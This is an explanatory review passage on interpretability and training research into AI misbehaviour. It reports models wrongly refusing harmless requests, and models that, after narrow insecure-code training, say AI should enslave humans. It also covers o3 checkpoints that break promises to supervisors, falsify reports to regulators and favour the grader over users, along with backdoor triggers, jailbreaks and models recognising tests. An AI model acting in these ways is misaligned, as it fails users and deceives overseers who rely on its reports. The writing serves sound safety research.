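The balance of training between refusals and helpful answers mattered, much as the ratio of reading to colour-naming practice did in the 1990 Stroop network. A request's similarity to the harmful ones also mattered, especially when the model had practised helpful answers too. But even with most of the training weight on helpful answers, the model refused most requests that resembled the harmful ones.

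The content of the helpful training examples made a larger difference than their number. Xue and colleagues combined the same refusal training with either about 22,000 general instructions or only 248 harmless requests built from the refusal triggers, with helpful answers in both sets. The Llama model refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems when trained with the general instructions, but only 1.0% when trained with the 248 requests. On a benchmark designed to provoke wrongful refusals, the rate fell from 99.9% to 59.2%, still far above the 16.8% before safety training. However, the model trained with the 248 requests complied with 2–8% of harmful requests, up from at most 1.4%.

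These experiments changed the training and measured the behaviour, so they are good evidence that training on harmful requests can make harmless wording trigger a refusal. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism. In Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused had internal states closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did, but this correlation doesn't show whether the model had classified the refused requests as harmful.

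### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model may refuse a harmless request because it misclassifies the request as harmful, or despite classifying it correctly. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found evidence of the second case in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

The researchers compared the model's internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At each position, harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster and harmless requests that it answered formed another. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes resembled.

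| Mistake | Nearest cluster at the end of the request | Nearest cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless request | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |
| Answers a harmful request | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |

The model's state at the end of the request therefore reflected whether the request was harmful, while its state a few tokens later reflected what the model was about to do. When the model wrongly refused a harmless request, the earlier state indicated that the request was harmless, but the later state indicated a refusal.

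Clusters alone can't show that the models use either signal, so the researchers also steered them. They obtained a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones at the end of the request. They took a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so counting refusals alone could not have distinguished the two.

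To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues appended a question to each harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not, so to call a request harmful it had to use a word that usually begins a helpful reply. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

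The change to "Certainly" is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't simply a push towards refusing, because such a push should have favoured "No". The result for the refusal direction is weaker because refusals often start with "No", so the steering may have favoured that word directly and hidden a change in the model's judgement.

Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. On one type of jailbreak against Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for a dedicated safety filter.

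Of the three cases in this section, wrongful refusal has the best evidence of separate processes inside the model. Zhao and colleagues identified two signals but did not trace the components that connect them. The word "kill" may outweigh a correct judgement of harmlessness, or it may weaken that judgement's effect on the decision. Telling these apart would require patching the internal state at the word "kill" and measuring how the refusal signal changes while holding the harmfulness signal fixed.

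### Narrow training that causes broad harm

Harmful behaviour can also spread from one subject to others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

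When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, the model produced similar code but did not become harmful elsewhere. The number of examples with flawed code therefore doesn't explain the effect by itself. The training seems to have strengthened something more general than writing bad code, but only when the flawed code would deceive the user.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues asked why models learn the general behaviour when a narrow one would fit the examples equally well. They trained models to give bad medical advice. Ordinary training made the models harmful on other subjects too, so the researchers had to add a penalty for changing behaviour elsewhere to get a model that was harmful only in medicine. For a parameter change of the same size, the general solution fitted the training data better than the narrow one. It also held up better when the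 parameters were randomly disturbed. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted towards the general one.

This closely resembles the account of grokking in which the circuit that needs smaller parameters takes over, except that here the efficient solution is the unwanted one. A mechanism that makes the model harmful on every subject may need smaller parameters than one that makes it harmful only in medicine, because the second must also detect when the subject is medicine.

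Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the narrow data about as well or better while staying better aligned on other questions. Turner and Soligo's penalty shows that narrow solutions exist, so together the results suggest that ordinary training rarely produces them.

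Zhang and colleagues also measured how the narrow training changed the models' internal activity. The changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on unrelated test prompts, as we would expect if training had strengthened one general mechanism. The models' activity on the test prompts before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned their answers would be afterwards, so earlier learning seems to affect where the harm appears.

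In 2025, OpenAI researchers found more direct evidence by comparing GPT-4o before and after harmful training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. Several features became more active after the training. The most influential, which they called the toxic persona, responds most strongly in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing this feature's activity in the original model produced harmful answers, and reducing it in the misaligned model made them less common.

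This is evidence of a mechanism inside the model, not only of a behaviour. GPT-4o probably learned to represent such characters from its original training text, and a small amount of new training gave that representation more control. The experiments show what pushes the model towards harmful answers, but they don't identify a separate mechanism that produces good ones.

### Whether retraining removes the harmful habit

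OpenAI's researchers also found the effect easy to reverse. Training the misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its harmful answers to zero on their tests. Most of the questions that had drawn harmful answers were unrelated to these examples, so the good behaviour spread as broadly as the bad behaviour had.

The retraining might have removed the harmful mechanism or only weakened its control over the output. The small number of examples does not prove that the mechanism is still there, because a few examples could disable it by changing a signal it depends on. Earlier experiments suggest that a flawed mechanism survived in at least one case, since Pythia kept its tendency to copy endings after fine-tuning had taught it the correct ones.

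Other studies have instead tested whether good mechanisms survive harmful training. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, then tried two ways of adding an honesty vector that had been extracted from the model before that training.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Honesty score |
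|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After risky financial advice | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| With honesty vector, first method | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| With honesty vector, second method | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

The harmful training did not change the model's representation of honesty so much that the vector stopped working. But even though steering raised honesty well above its original level, it removed only about half of the misaligned answers. The result shows that the later layers can respond to an honesty signal, but not that the misaligned model still produces its own signal and something else outweighs it.

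Zhao and colleagues came closer to showing this. When further training taught a model to accept harmful requests, its refusals largely disappeared but its internal harmfulness signal hardly changed. The model could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the training had mostly changed how it used that information. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may help explain emergent misalignment. In their models, the refusal direction was similar across different kinds of harm, while the harmfulness direction varied. Training that acts on the shared refusal signal could therefore affect many subjects at once.

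None of these results shows whether a harmful mechanism survives benign retraining. One test would be to amplify the toxic persona feature in the retrained model and see whether the harmful answers return as easily as before. Another would be to repeat the harmful training. If the habit returns after far fewer examples than it took the first time, some of the original mechanism probably survived.

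### Siding with the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be another model or a set of automatic tests, and its scores don't always match what the developers want. A model can therefore learn to do the intended task, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second strategy reward-seeking. In one of its examples, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one after a stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

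The two strategies produce the same answer whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, so the researchers created a conflict:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences exchanged.
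3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences.
4. They compared how often each copy used a given style.

If the style is f, the gap is

gap = logit(rate of f when the grader prefers f) − logit(rate of f when the grader opposes f)

The logit of a rate p is log(p / (1 − p)), so the gap is in the same units as the margin. A positive gap means the model follows the grader.

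The documents had to describe both the user's and the grader's preferences. In early trials, the researchers taught models only one party's preference, and the models inferred that others would share it. A model that adopted the grader's style could then have been trying to please the user. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve a preference stated there or recognise it as a test.

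They applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party the grader opposed. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Training therefore seems to have increased the influence of the grader in particular, not of authorities in general. The size of the increase varied, and the evidence was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

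Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these demands. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

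| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds (calculated from these rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was thus least honest when its developers supposedly most wanted honesty. It already broke its promises close to 87% of the time before reading any of the documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Their main effect was to lower that rate to 9% when the grader was described as rewarding honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave similar results.

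The method also worked reasonably well on models whose preferences the researchers already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, it ranked the grader slightly above users even for the version trained to please users. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. For one coding style, it favoured the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

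The evidence for o3 distinguishes two behaviours, but not two mechanisms. The experiment shows that what a model has learned about the grader can change what it does, but not how. The model might have one mechanism for pleasing the grader and another for following the user's intentions, or it might have a single mechanism that works out what somebody wants and does it, with training changing whose wishes it follows. Something similar happens in sycophancy, where the same late attention heads can deliver either the user's answer or the model's own.

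Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from the internals of other models. Anthropic detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So that model uses information about the grader, but the experiment doesn't show that it also has a separate mechanism that would otherwise have followed the developers' intentions.

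Reinforcement learning may not always make a model more sensitive to its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji compared Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not reproduce the increase. This was a small project on one model, and Olmo 3 differs from o3 in many ways, so the result doesn't overturn the original finding.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

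Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, describes mathematically how such behaviours spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

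Training in more environments could weaken tricks that work in only one of them without weakening a strategy that works in all of them, because only the tricks get less practice. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts, spread evenly across its environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one gets practice from 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, it gets practice from 10. The general strategy can get practice from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

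An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to a similar hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training was varied enough. The threshold for dominance was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in the initial frequency of reward-seeking required multiplying the variety by about the same factor.

How fast a trait spreads also depends on how common it already is. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes. Its central term is the covariance between a trait and success. If a share p of a model's answers have the trait, and these earn an average reward of r₁ while the others earn r₀, then

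covariance = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Suppose answers with the trait earn a reward of 0.6 and the others 0.5. The covariance between trait and reward is 0.025 when half the answers have the trait, but only about 0.001 when 1% do, so the same reward advantage has about 25 times less effect when the trait is rare.

Under the equation, a trait can spread without earning the reward itself, if it happens to occur in the same answers as something the grader rewards. The paper calls this hitchhiking. The method can also track traits in a model's internal activity, which might help show whether a mechanism, and not only a behaviour, becomes more common during training.

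Variety in training environments alone doesn't explain why a model would satisfy the grader at the user's expense. Doing what the user intends also works across environments, so varied training should strengthen it too. If the two strategies always earn the same reward, r₁ − r₀ is zero and this kind of selection favours neither. Reward-seeking gains an advantage only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants, or where reward-seeking is easier to learn. The o3 results don't test the prediction about variety, because the checkpoints differed in amount of training and the experiment didn't vary the number of environments separately.

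### What ordinary tests and retraining can miss

A test can't reveal which mechanism is in control if both give the same answer. Højmark and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. It would have scored perfectly on any number of such levels. Honesty tests have the same weakness if the model is honest only because it expects the grader to reward honesty.

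Conflict cases, like incongruent trials in the Stroop task, are the obvious remedy, but capable models may recognise them as tests. When a prompt set the grader's preference against the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the contrast as a test and chose the user's style. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model can pass such a test by seeking reward, just as it passes ordinary tests, so the researchers taught the preferences in advance and then gave the models normal tasks.

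Another problem is that tests can miss rare contexts that change which behaviour wins. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The model often gave harmful answers to other questions when the trigger was present, but almost never did without it. If such a context occurs in one prompt out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has only about a 10% chance of including it. A result from one kind of task may therefore not hold for another, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified set of inputs.

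A model may refuse every harmful request in a test and still be close to complying with some of them, so measuring the margin between refusal and compliance, as well as the model's answers, would help with both problems.

Similarly, training against a bad behaviour can change the outcome only on the cases it covers. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty that had confined harmful behaviour to medicine, the behaviour spread with further training. In small networks, a correct rule also lost control after researchers removed the examples that had favoured it. A developer who adds good examples to suppress a habit should therefore retest the model after any later training without those examples.

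Punishing a reward-seeking model for dishonesty could make it more honest in general, or could only teach it which situations the grader checks. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier study of training against scheming, in which the improvement carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Inoculation prompting is meant to remove the conflict during training by telling the model that the behaviour the grader happens to reward is acceptable there. This partly prevents the behaviour from spreading, much as the request for a security class did in Betley's experiment, but models trained this way can still generalise badly.
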